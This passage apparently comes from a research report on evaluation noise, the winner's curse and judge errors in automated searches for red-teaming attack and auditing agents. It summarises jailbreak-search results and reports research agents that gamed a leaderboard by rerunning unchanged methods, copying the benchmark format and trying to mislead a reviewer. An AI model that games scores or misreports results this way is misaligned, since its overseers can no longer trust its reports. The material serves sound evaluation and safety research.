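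Arnold and Beyer, in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, found a similar trade-off in a search that takes random steps toward the optimum of a smooth function. Under strong noise, the version with fresh scores got worse on average over a wide range of step sizes. The version with stored scores never got worse on average, though it could go a long time without accepting a step. The inflated score of its current solution made it reject many steps that only looked better by chance.

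But that margin grew larger than was useful, so Arnold and Beyer suggest that rescoring the incumbent occasionally may work better than rescoring it always or never. This seems a sensible starting point for an agent search, although the function they studied is far simpler than anything a red team would optimize.

They also warn against adjusting step size based on how often the search accepts a step. A common rule treats frequent rejections as a sign that the steps are too large. When the incumbent's score is inflated, the search rejects small steps too, so the rule keeps shrinking them until progress almost stops. A proposer told to make smaller edits after a series of rejections could get stuck in the same way.

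Hu and Tang compared the two approaches in one setting, where a model rewrites its instructions for classifying questions. Over three runs, loops that drew 64 new questions every round accepted 33 edits, compared with 16 for loops that kept the same 64. Of the edits accepted with new questions, 39% were harmful, compared with 25% of those accepted with the same questions. The final held-out gains were 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 with the same ones. Drift would produce this pattern, but the difference in harmful edits could easily be chance, and the loops with new questions also had fewer valid candidates to choose from.

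### When most edits make the agent worse

A search that tries one candidate per round doesn't pick the highest of several scores, but its accepted gains are still too high on average. Accepting a candidate is also a form of selection, because a lucky score makes the candidate more likely to pass.

This bias is worse for harmful edits. Hu and Tang consider a candidate that is worse than the incumbent by one standard error of the measured gain. The search accepts it only if the noise exceeds one standard error, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the noise averages 1.53 standard errors, so the logged gain averages 0.53 standard errors even though the edit made performance worse by a full standard error. With 256 fresh episodes per version and success rates near 50%, a standard error is 4.4 points. An edit that lowers the success rate by 4.4 points would then appear, when accepted,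 to raise it by 2.3 points on average.

The next table applies their model to a population of edits whose true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. The search tries one candidate per round and runs both versions on separate fresh episodes. The gains are averages over accepted edits.

| Average effect of an edit | Episodes per version | Edits accepted | Reported gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
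| 0 points | 16 | 50% | 14.7 points | 1.1 points |
| −5 points | 16 | 39% | 13.0 points | −3.7 points |
| −5 points | 256 | 23% | 3.9 points | 0.0 points |

When the average edit is harmful, the overstatement rises from 13.6 to 16.7 points. About one edit in six is a real improvement, but with 16 episodes the search can hardly distinguish these from the rest. The search therefore makes the agent worse on average, even though every accepted edit appears to improve it. Even with 256 episodes per version, accepting every apparent improvement leaves the agent no better or worse on average. It is realistic to assume that most edits do harm, because Hu and Tang found this in most of their loops after the first rewrite.

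Testing more candidates per round can lead to a worse result. Hu and Tang consider an extreme case in which every edit does the same small amount of harm. Suppose each edit lowers the true success rate by 2 points and the search scores each version on 16 fresh episodes. The search accepts an edit in about 45% of rounds with one candidate per round and in about 76% with four, because each extra candidate is another chance of a lucky score. With four candidates, the true success rate falls by about 1.5 points per round, or 30 points over 20 rounds if the conditions stay the same.

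More episodes help little in this case. With 256 per version, the search still accepts a harmful edit in 62% of rounds, because a loss of 2 points is small even compared with the reduced noise. This is a worst case, since most searches will have some good edits to find, but a search that has already made the obvious improvements may come close to it.

### Where the model is too simple

The formulas assume that errors and true effects are normally distributed. A success rate over 16 episodes can take only 17 values, so ties are common. The noise is also smaller and lopsided near 0% or 100%, so a single value of *e* does not suit both weak and strong agents.

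The true effects are often not normal either. In Hu and Tang's runs, a few rewrites did catastrophic damage, which increases the spread *s* and makes the scores seem more reliable than they are for choosing between ordinary candidates. They used the model to predict what fraction of a winner's lead was real and compared that with the fraction observed on held-out questions. The prediction was off by 0.064 on average when they assumed normal effects, and by 0.034 when they used the actual distribution. That is close enough for planning, but the predictions used held-out scores for every candidate, which a search would not normally have.

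The model also assumes fresh episodes in every round, but many searches reuse the same tasks. Part of the incumbent's luck may then come from tasks that happen to suit it, and these tasks can also suit a lightly edited copy. This makes the copy more likely to be accepted, but it also means that the new incumbent's score is still inflated. If the proposer sees which tasks failed, it can also tailor its edits to them.

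The fresh-episode model cannot predict the net effect of reusing questions. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 reused questions, the measured gains from edits accepted after the first were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in the model. Lock-in would explain the difference, since an incumbent's inflated score makes later gains look smaller, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

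Finally, the model treats the candidates' true effects as independent. In practice, one proposer usually writes all the candidates from the same feedback, and four versions of one idea give the search less to choose from than four different ideas. In the formulas, *s* should therefore be the spread within a round. A team that estimates it by pooling candidates from many rounds will probably overestimate how reliable its scores are.

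Scores for attack and auditing agents are also noisier than scores for the instructions Hu and Tang studied. Hu and Tang's loops scored each instruction once per question and stored the answer, so variance between repeated runs had little effect. In an agent search, this variance makes the scores less reliable and the winner's curse larger for the same true spread and number of tasks.

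## How often accepted improvements are spurious in agent searches

The winner's curse explains why accepted edits tend to look better than they are. In 2026, several groups measured how often real searches accept spurious improvements by rescoring accepted versions on new episodes. They studied prompts, coding agents and web agents, not attack or auditing agents, but most of those searches accept new versions in the same way.

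The results use two measures, and one can be high while the other is low. The false-acceptance rate is the share of accepted edits that are not improvements. The overstatement is the reported gain minus the held-out gain. A search that accepts one edit that adds 50 points and four that do nothing has a false-acceptance rate of 80%, even though its final agent is 50 points better. A search that accepts a single edit that appeared to add 20 points but actually adds 2 has a false-acceptance rate of 0% and an overstatement of 18 points.

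### How many accepted edits are false

Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, counted false acceptances in a deliberately simple loop. A small Qwen2.5 model answers school maths problems while following a system prompt (standing instructions). In each round, another model proposes one edit to the prompt, and the loop keeps the edit if it raises the score on a fixed set of 40 problems. Shawn called an acceptance false if the edit did not raise accuracy on 120 other problems that the loop never used. *PACE* mainly proposes a stricter acceptance test, but the results below are for the ordinary rule of keeping any edit that raises the score.

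In one experiment, Shawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so each run had one very large gain to find. In the other, no large gain was available, and the model ran at a temperature of 0.7, which made its scores vary.

| Large gain available? | Model size (parameters) | Edits accepted per run | False | Change in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points |
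| Yes | 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points |
| No | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points |
| No | 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points |
| No | 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 points |

Results were similar on two other sets of questions. When a large gain was available, 11% and 43% of accepted improvements were false, compared with 67% to 93% when none was.

The individual percentages are rough. Shawn ran the loop five times per model with the planted instruction and three times without it, so the 42% is based on about 17 accepted edits. In a sensitivity check, either 42% or 53% of the edits accepted by the same keep-the-higher loop were false, although the only difference was a setting that this rule doesn't use.

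The 120-problem audit is also imprecise. If two prompts get different results on a fifth of the problems, the measured difference between them has a standard error of about 4 points, so the audit can't reliably distinguish an edit worth 2 points from a useless one. A high rate of false acceptances doesn't necessarily mean much damage, because "false" includes edits that change nothing. The largest model accepted about 40 edits over three runs, all false, and ended exactly as accurate as it began.

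It is less clear whether such a loop makes an agent worse. Shawn's smallest model lost 4.9 points on average. Hu and Tang also saw a loss in their exploratory runs, but could not confirm it in eight new runs on the same task with a plan fixed in advance. Those loops ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy, which is within the noise, while their search scores rose by 12.5 points.

False acceptances also occur with far larger batches. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit a conventional machine-learning program for 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round. The searches reused a batch of either 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and the researchers checked the accepted changes on 50,000 others. Up to 20.7% of acceptances were false, depending on the selection method. Few agent searches would have the budget for even 2,000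 examples.

In *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), edits accepted under the keep-the-higher rule broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the tasks that the agent could already solve, depending on the benchmark and model. These percentages are not false-acceptance rates, because an edit that breaks five tasks and fixes ten is still an improvement. Some of the "broken" tasks might also have failed if the researchers had rerun the old version.

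### How far reported gains exceed real ones

The most careful measurements of overstatement come from Hu and Tang's pre-registered study. They ran eight loops for each of four combinations of model and task. In each loop, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions per round for 20 rounds, scoring them on the same questions every round. Hu and Tang then scored the results on 600 held-out questions.

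The final search score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points above with 256. This gap only approximates the overstatement of the gain, because the starting instruction's score on the same questions can also be too high or too low. After correcting for that, the overstatement in the second half of the runs averaged 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

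Hu and Tang found the same bias in two published prompt optimizers. GEPA revises an instruction based on its failures on a few training tasks, and returns the version that scores highest on a validation set reused throughout the search. MIPROv2 generates a fixed pool of instructions and searches it for the best one. The table shows results with 16 validation items, averaged over five runs.

| Optimizer and task | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
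|---|---|---|
| GEPA, classifying questions | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| GEPA, classifying bank customers' messages | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GEPA, school maths | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| MIPROv2, classifying bank customers' messages | 5 points | −1.6 points |

(These are the scores the optimizers use internally. GEPA's developers reported their published results on separate test sets.)

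With 256 validation items and the same budget, GEPA's reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. However, the larger set did not produce better agents. Even after a longer run, the real gain on question classification was 19.0 points with 256 items and 18.5 with 16. The small set was less reliable, but it required so few evaluations per candidate that GEPA could build a pool of 91 candidates instead of 9, which may have made up for the poorer choices.

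MIPROv2 chooses from about the same pool of instructions whatever the validation set's size, so a small set brings no such benefit. Increasing the set from 16 to 256 items raised MIPROv2's real gain on question classification from 5.8 to 11.4 points. Hu and Tang's own loops also tried the same number of candidates with either batch size. The larger batch raised the smaller model's real gain on question classification from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but made no clear difference on school maths.

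Zeng and colleagues found an equally large discrepancy in coding agents. They ran GEPA and another method, SkillOpt-Lite, eight times each with two models on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. The searches scored each version once on 18 validation tasks, and by the end they showed average gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers scored every version about eight more times on the same tasks, the average changes ranged from +0.4 to −3.2 points.

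The difference came from variation between repeated runs, not from an easy batch, since the tasks were the same both times. One task in 18 is worth 5.6 points, so a version needed only one or two lucky successes to produce the reported gain. SkillOpt-Lite ran for only three rounds, so this did not require a long search.

In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) searched over small programs that chain together language models to write code. Each generation had 20 candidates, scored on 25 problems. In two of the searches, the best candidates solved 88% and 84% of the problems. On the full benchmark of 164 problems, the same programs averaged 57% and 60% over five runs. Some of that drop may come from easier problems in the search batches, but even if all 20 candidates were equally good, the best of their scores on 25 problems would be about 18 points above their true solve rate by chance.

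McAndrews also reports a smaller effect, in which scores from a single run of the full benchmark fell by a relative 5 to 7% (3 to 5 percentage points) when averaged over five runs. Programs that no search had selected showed the same drop, so the winner's curse cannot fully explain it.

### Can a search tell which version is better?

A search can fail because the proposer never writes a better version or because the search doesn't identify one. Zeng and colleagues tested these possibilities separately. They first had a model write 100 skills (reusable written instructions for an agent) and ran each one 16 times on 10 new Terminal-Bench tasks.

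The best skill succeeded in 57.5% of its runs, compared with an average of 49.2%. That gap alone is weak evidence that the skill was better, because the luckiest of 100 equally good skills could lead the average by nearly 10 points over 160 runs. But the best skills for each task scored about 3 points above the simulated null described earlier, so the proposer had written some skills that really were better, at least on particular tasks.

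They then tested whether common selection rules could find the better skills in a second pool of 100. For each of 11 tasks, they gave a rule one episode per skill and estimated the skill's true quality from the remaining episodes. Choosing by success or failure picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. SkillOpt-Lite's and GEPA's rules used two episodes and were right 48.6% of the time. Language models that read the full transcripts did no better, at 45% to 49%.

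A single episode gives very little information about which version is better. If ties are broken at random, the better version wins with probability 50% plus half the difference in success rates. A version with a success rate 10 percentage points higher would therefore win only 55% of the time on one episode, compared with about 71% on 16. The experiment is good evidence against choosing on one or two episodes, but it doesn't show that larger batches would fail too.

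In the same experiment, skills that were worse than the starting agent made up 30.5% of the pool but 62.1% of those accepted after one episode. However, the 95% interval around 62.1% runs from 19% to 100%. It includes 30.5%, the rate expected from accepting skills at random, so the data cannot show whether selection did worse than chance.

### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

A harness is everything around an agent's language model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control code. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatically rewritten harnesses help on new tasks. They divided Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the success rate on the final test was 63.2% with both the original and the rewritten harnesses.

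The individual models changed by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points. With only 34 tasks, each run twice, the test could easily miss a real gain of a few points. Ten tasks are also too few for choosing between harnesses, so the search may not have picked the best one.

Harness evolution was also compared with simpler ways of spending the same budget on all 89 tasks. The simplest, running the original agent five times per task and having the model select one attempt, raised the average success rate from 68.2% to 72.3%, while an evolved harness scored 67.4%.

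When the methods could also see the results of each task's tests, an evolved harness reached 69.7% on a single attempt, up from 67.6%. The original agent reached 82.0% when it ran five times on each task and any passing attempt counted. That comparison favours repeated attempts, because the same tests are used to choose the attempt and to grade it. But the evolved harnesses reached only 79.0% even when a success in any of five attempts counted. Most of the apparent benefit of evolution came from trying each task several times.

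Harness evolution worked much better in long games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out unfamiliar rules by playing, letting Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its harness raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Each model had the same number of actions with and without harness changes. The changes included tools for comparing successive frames of a game. On five other games, the average gains were 6.4 points for Opus and 3.9 for Terra.

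These gains are real, but they don't show whether an accepted edit will help on the next game. The agent rewrote its harness for one game while playing it, and its best result counted as its score, which is a sensible measure if the aim is to do well at that game.

Some searches do find improvements that carry over. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments on simulated household tasks, two methods raised held-out success by 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent had kept only the last two steps of its history, and in one run, changing that setting alone gained 29 points. An edit that helps on most tasks at once is easy to detect even with noisy scores. (Some other large gains came from flaws in the scoring.)

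A search with a small validation set can also find a real gain. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that used only 24 validation tasks. On 500 held-out tasks, its final prompt beat the original by 0.079 in average reward, a difference well outside the noise. The reward was a composite score that included several measures of citation quality, so each task probably provided more information than a success-or-failure result would have.

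Agents can also change themselves without any acceptance step. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied web agents that write lessons from each task into memory and use them on later tasks. Across three runs of each experiment, adding memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases, and the best and worst runs differed by up to 10.4 points. One method gained an average of 1.5 points on the WebArena benchmark, which could be chance, and lost 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled the tasks.

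### Why there is no single rate

In Shawn's experiments alone, the false-acceptance rate of the keep-the-higher rule ran from 11% to 100%. Much of that range comes from differences in the quality of the proposer's candidates. Suppose the incumbent succeeds 50% of the time, and the search scores it and a candidate on fresh episodes, keeping the candidate if it scores higher. The table shows what share of acceptances would be false.

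| Candidates that are 10 points better | All other candidates | False with 16 episodes | False with 256 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | equally good | 40% | 33% |
| Half | 10 points worse | 26% | 1% |
| One in ten | equally good | 86% | 81% |
| One in ten | 10 points worse | 76% | 8% |

When good candidates are rare, most acceptances are false with the smaller batch. A larger batch helps a lot if the other candidates are clearly worse than the incumbent, but hardly at all if they are equally good. The keep-the-higher rule accepts nearly half of the equally good candidates at any batch size, because two equal versions rarely tie and either is equally likely to score higher. This may be one reason Shawn's false-acceptance rate did not fall when the set grew from 20 to 80 problems, although three runs per setting are too few to be sure.

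Good candidates also become rarer as a search proceeds. In Hu and Tang's question-classification loops, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites improved on a one-sentence starting instruction. Across all their settings, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round were improvements.

The starting point therefore matters as much as the method. Loops using a newer Qwen model gained 37 to 39 points on held-out questions when they started from the one-sentence instruction. When they started from a competent instruction, the reported gain with 16 questions was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2. With 256 questions, the reported gain was 5.4 points and held-out accuracy rose by 4.3. A red team that starts from an already tuned agent should expect results closer to those from the competent instruction.

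More attempts can also inflate the apparent gain. With 16 validation items, GEPA's apparent gain on question classification exceeded its real gain by 19.6 points after 1,000 scored attempts and by 26.5 points after 2,250. The real gain fell slightly, from 19.2 points to 18.5.

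## What differs for attack and auditing agents

A brief literature search found no study that counts false acceptances inside a red-teaming or auditing search. The errors measured in other agent searches probably occur in these searches too, but the evidence of how large they are is indirect.

Yuan and colleagues came closest to checking this. They tested the systems from successive generations of an AgenticRed search on tasks the search had not used. Success on those tasks rose over the generations, so the search was finding real improvements. But they tested only one search this way, and did not count how many of its ten winners were worse than the one before.

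Gautam and colleagues ran three versions of AutoRISE for 30 cycles each against the same target. The coding agent could change only numerical settings in the first version, could also add attack templates in the second, and could rewrite the whole program in the third. The best cycles reached success rates of 55%, 83% and 85%, but the averages over the last 13 cycles were 46%, 64% and 79%. Adding templates therefore looks almost as good as rewriting the whole program if we compare best cycles, but is 15 points worse if we compare averages. Some of the difference between best and average is real, because the late cycles include edits that the agent then reverted, but luck also inflates a single best cycle more than an average.

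### Attacks that worked once

In a search against two well-defended models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, Gautam and colleagues collected 200 prompts that had succeeded and ran the whole set three more times. An individual prompt succeeded again only about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. But the success rate of the whole set varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

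Both can hold because the overall rate is an average. If 200 prompts each work 30% of the time, nobody can predict which ones will work in a given run, but about 60 of them will. More generally, let *m* be the average success rate of *n* prompts and *r* the chance that a prompt which worked in one run works in another. The standard deviation of the overall rate between runs is then:

SD = √( *m*(1 − *r*) / *n* )

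The set's success rate was 12.2% on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini, so if *r* is the reported replay rate, the formula gives 2.1 and 2.8 points. The observed spread is a little smaller, but three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. With 16 prompts instead of 200, the formula gives 7.4 and 9.8 points, so a search that scores small batches can't assume its scores will be as stable as the full set's.

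These prompts also show the winner's curse at work on single attacks. Each of them had beaten at least one of the two targets, so the search's own records would put their success rate at 100%. On the rerun, the rates on the two targets add up to 39%. On average, then, a prompt works at most 39% of the time on the target it originally beat. (Gautam and colleagues report the rerun rates as their results, which avoids the problem.)

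Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, measured how much individual attacks differ in how often they succeed. They had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each 50 times against a GPT-4o target, with GPT-4o also as the judge. Many attacks almost never worked, while others worked far more often. A single try can easily put an attack in the wrong group.

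They then used the repeated scores to improve the attack generator. A model read pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates and wrote extra instructions for the generator. For comparison, they also ran the procedure with pairs in which one attack had succeeded and the other had failed on a single try. Both versions improved the generator, but the one with repeated scores improved it more.

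A likely reason is that many of the single-try pairs contained no real difference. Two attacks that both work 30% of the time get different results on a single try 42% of the time, and the model then tries to explain a difference that is due to chance. With 50 tries each, their measured rates differ by 20 points or more only about 4% of the time. However, the experiment used one model in every role, and scoring the attacks took 19,200 runs instead of 384. The experiment also doesn't show whether repeating tries is a better use of a fixed budget than writing more attacks.

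### When almost every episode fails

Against a well-defended target, most batches may contain no successes. In AutoRISE's search against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, its initial techniques stalled at a success rate of 1 to 2%. The search recorded 258 successes over its first 150 cycles, an average of fewer than two per cycle.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 16 episodes | Chance of no success in 64 episodes | Episodes for a 95% chance of at least one |
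|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 53% | 299 |
| 2% | 72% | 27% | 149 |
| 5% | 44% | 4% | 59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% | 29 |

At a true rate of 2%, the standard error on 16 episodes is 3.5 points, which is smaller than the 12.5 points at 50% but nearly twice the rate itself. Suppose a search compares a 2% attacker with a 4% attacker on 16 episodes each. The better one scores higher 38% of the time, the worse one scores higher 16% of the time, and they tie the other 46%, usually at zero. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 1,140 episodes per attacker.

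One lucky success can also block progress for a long time. If the incumbent has a stored score of 1 out of 16, a candidate with a true rate of 6% beats it only 25% of the time.

AutoRISE's composite score makes this worse because a tenth of its weight goes to the share of targets with at least one success. With two targets, the first success on either one adds 0.05 to the score. The success rate would have to rise by more than 8 percentage points to add as much.

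A finer score is most useful here because it can distinguish a flat refusal from a near miss. AutoRISE's judges also rate the severity of each response from 0 to 5, and AgenticRed gives its attack systems access to the judge's confidence. The earlier caution about partial credit still applies, since near misses are useful only if they correlate with real successes.

Scores also stop being informative at the top of the scale. AgenticRed reached 100% on one target, Qwen3-8B, within two generations, after which no candidate could score higher. If that score came from 50 tasks, the true rate could be as low as 94%.

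### Gains too large to be luck

Some attack searches find improvements that noise cannot explain. On Llama-2-7B, an older open model, Yuan and colleagues report a 96% success rate for AgenticRed's best system, compared with 60% for the best earlier method. The search started from two simpler systems that scored 4% and 50%. If ten systems each had a true success rate of 60%, the best of their scores on 50 tasks would average about 71%, which is too far below 96% for luck to explain the difference.

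The researchers also checked whether the system had only learned to score well with one judge. Under a second judge, which gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.58, compared with 0.12 for the strongest rival they tested that way. It still led, but its success looks much less complete by this measure. Five people then reviewed 200 responses, and their majority vote confirmed 138 of the 151 that the original judge had counted as successes. If the same share of successes is real on Llama-2-7B, the 96% becomes about 88%, still far above 60%.

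The system also scored 100% on two other sets of harmful requests and between 48% and 100% on nine proprietary models that the search had never used. It lost its advantage on the two hardest models, where it scored 60% and 48%, compared with a rival method's published scores of 67.9% and 47.5%.

These checks don't settle how much of the gain comes from better attacks and how much from more attempts. AgenticRed counts a task as a success if its system eventually finds a prompt that works, and the system may query the target many times along the way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this can matter. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is:

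1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attack that works on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. One published comparison allowed one method that many attempts and its rival only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the original requests, without any attack, 50 times each to a Llama 2 model and counted a request as a success if any of the 50 attempts worked. The success rate was 83%, close to the 88% that another group had reported for the best of 17 attack methods on that model, although the two groups used different judges.

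A search that scores this way can raise its score just by making more attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, going from 5 attempts per task to 10 raises the success rate from 23% to 40%. The extra attempts may be useful if real attackers can also retry, but they don't make the attack itself better. Giving every candidate the same number of queries separates the effect of a better attack from the effect of more attempts.

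### What the score is for

How much evaluation noise matters depends on how the team will use the result. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that produces an "existence proof" from red-teaming that produces a measurement. To show that a failure is possible, a team needs one example it can reproduce. The number of candidates tried and the winning agent's luck don't matter, because fresh replays of the example are free of selection bias as long as the team leaves out the original success.

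However, one failed replay is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. An attack that works 29% of the time has an 18% chance of failing five replays in a row, and it takes nine replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it work again. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a sensible standard for reporting such findings. It measures both how often independent trials trigger a failure again and how many of a sample of findings experts reject.

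*REPRO* (2026) reports that repeated runs of an evolutionary search for attacks elicited mostly the same harmful behaviours, although the number of queries varied. For a developer deciding whether a behaviour needs fixing, that consistency may be more useful than a prompt that works every time.

Published attack rates and detection rates need to be unbiased estimates. If an auditing agent's score is too high, people will trust a clean audit too much. Suppose one model in five has a hidden behaviour, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor detects the behaviour 70% of the time, three clean audits reduce the chance that a model has it to 0.7%. If the true detection rate is only 50%, the chance is still 3%, more than four times as high. These figures assume that the audits are independent, but an auditor that misses a behaviour once will often miss it again for the same reason,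 so the remaining risk is probably higher.

An inflated attack rate makes the current target look more vulnerable than it is. It can also make a useless patch look effective. If a developer patches a model and reruns the attacks that worked before, attacks that succeed on 29% of replays will fail 71% of the time even if the patch does nothing. The developer should also rerun the attacks on the unpatched model and compare the results.

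The error can reverse when the team uses its chosen attacker on the next target. If the search kept an attacker that scored well by luck and discarded a stronger one, the next evaluation will find fewer failures than it could have, and the new target will look safer than it is. Running more episodes on that target measures the weaker attacker more precisely, but doesn't show what the stronger one would have found.

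Even an accurate score on one target may be a poor guide to the next. Yuan and colleagues tested two evolved systems on the same seven proprietary models. The one that had scored 100% on its own search target, Qwen3-8B, averaged 70%, while the one that had scored 96% on Llama-2-7B averaged 85%. (The second used about six times as many queries per success, which may explain some of its lead.)

AutoRISE shows an even clearer reversal. Prompts from its search against four easier models succeeded 58 to 91% of the time on those models, but only 21% and 23% of the time on two new models, Grok 4 and Kimi-K2.5. Prompts from its search against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini did much worse on their own targets, but succeeded 44.5% and 40.5% of the time on the same two new models. A team choosing an attacker for future models should therefore search against several different targets and keep others for testing.

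### Judge errors

More episodes make all these estimates more precise, but they don't correct the judge. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the judge will report on average:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two targets both have a true attack rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two targets, so it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. The same can happen with two attackers on one target.

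The rewritten judging instructions that Gautam and colleagues adopted raised the judges' precision (the share of reported successes that are real) to 91.3%. They also lowered the share of real successes that the judges recognized, from 90.6% to 86.0% on average across three sets of human-labelled responses. This is a good trade for a search, which would otherwise collect agents that get the target to discuss a topic harmlessly. On one of the three sets, the published figures imply that the judges had wrongly passed about two thirds of the harmless responses and that the new instructions cut this to 12%.

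Those labelled sets contain many borderline responses. Against a target that mostly gives flat refusals, judges make far fewer mistakes, but each mistake distorts the results more. Suppose a judge passes every real success and 1% of failures. If an attacker succeeds 50% of the time, about 1% of the reported successes are false, but if it succeeds 2% of the time, about a third are. Counting a task as a success when any of many attempts succeeds makes the problem worse. With 50 failed attempts per task, the same judge would wrongly report a success on 39% of tasks.

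*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of five attack methods. On a balanced set of real successes and failures, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. In one case, the attack with the highest reported success rate fell to last place after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. That attack samples very many responses, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

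One of those judges is the classifier that AgenticRed used, which agreed with human reviewers on 88.5% of responses in Yuan and colleagues' study. The results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* probably differ because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. Its accuracy figures therefore don't apply to an average episode, but they may well apply to the episodes that decide which candidate wins.

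Adding more judges is not a reliable solution either, because on some behaviours in *A Coin Flip for Safety* the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The paper instead recommends collecting several flagged responses per behaviour before counting a success. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target and attack method. In a search, that means having people label a sample of episodes from both the incumbent and the candidate, at least when a large gain depends on the judge's verdict.

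Auditing searches would face a version of this problem. The AuditBench investigator needs only one of its ten guesses to match, so a search could raise the score by teaching the investigator to make broader guesses that fit more behaviours. Ten vague guesses about a real model would be much less useful than the score suggests. Measuring how often the judge finds a match on models without the planted behaviour would reveal some of this inflation.

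### Scoring shortcuts

A grader can work exactly as written and still reward the wrong thing. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks for agent searches. For each gain, they picked the one-sentence instruction that seemed most responsible and added only that sentence to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, the added sentence reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. Usually it specified the only answer format that the grader accepted.

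Most of the gain disappeared once the researchers repaired the graders, as described earlier, and it did not return when they reran the searches. Repeated scoring would not have exposed the problem, because a shortcut that works on nearly every task produces a large, stable gain that would pass a careful statistical test.

None of these benchmarks involved attacks or audits, but the one-sentence test would work for them too. If a single instruction accounts for most of an attacker's improvement, a person can read it and decide whether it describes a better attack or a way to satisfy the judge. The test can't prove that a gain is false, because a real improvement may also fit in a sentence.

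*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) builds a similar check into an automated attack search. After every ten iterations, a model that does not design attacks reviews the recent results, partly to look for successes that satisfy the judge's wording without actually compromising the target. One such case is enough to trigger its most serious warning, which the model proposing attacks then reads. This check is useful, but a language model reviewing another model's verdicts may miss the same errors, so people should still read some of the transcripts. The warning is also only advice, and a stricter design would remove the doubtful successes from the score.

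### Agents that resubmit the same work

When the proposer is an autonomous agent, it may also discover the evaluation noise and exploit it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to make small models safer. Five agents at a time worked on one problem, such as deception or sycophancy, and a separate evaluator scored each submission for a shared leaderboard.

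A monitor then read the records of all 1,601 submissions, including the agents' reasoning, and the researchers excluded 39 of them (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of the 39, an agent had rerun an unchanged method hoping for a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated the benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer, but only rerunning ever succeeded. One rerun of a method that already worked well reached the top three of its leaderboard.

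The 2.4% covers only what the monitor could recognize, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. These agents were also improving safety training, and the rate could be quite different in a search for attackers or auditors. But AutoRISE's coding agent, for example, could also repeat a disappointing run and record only the better score, because it starts its own evaluation runs and keeps its own log of the results.

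This form of cheating is the winner's curse with a single candidate, because the best of ten scores for one agent is inflated as much as the best score among ten equally good agents. Rerunning an agent does no harm if the search averages all its scores, so the evaluator, not the agent, should log every score. The evaluator should also recognize resubmitted versions and add their new episodes to the old ones. It should ignore differences in details such as comments and variable names, which an agent could change to get around an exact comparison.

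## Resampling: how often to score each candidate

Resampling means scoring the same candidate on more episodes and averaging the results. Running four times as many episodes halves the standard error, but a search with a fixed budget can then test only a quarter as many candidates. A team can fix the number of episodes in advance, raise it as the search goes on, or let it depend on how unstable the scores are.

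### Why a fixed number stalls

Scoring every candidate the same number of times is the simplest choice. The team knows beforehand how many evaluations it will need, and all the scores are about equally precise. The drawback appears later in the search. Researchers found this in evolution strategies, which randomly change a list of numbers and keep the best results.

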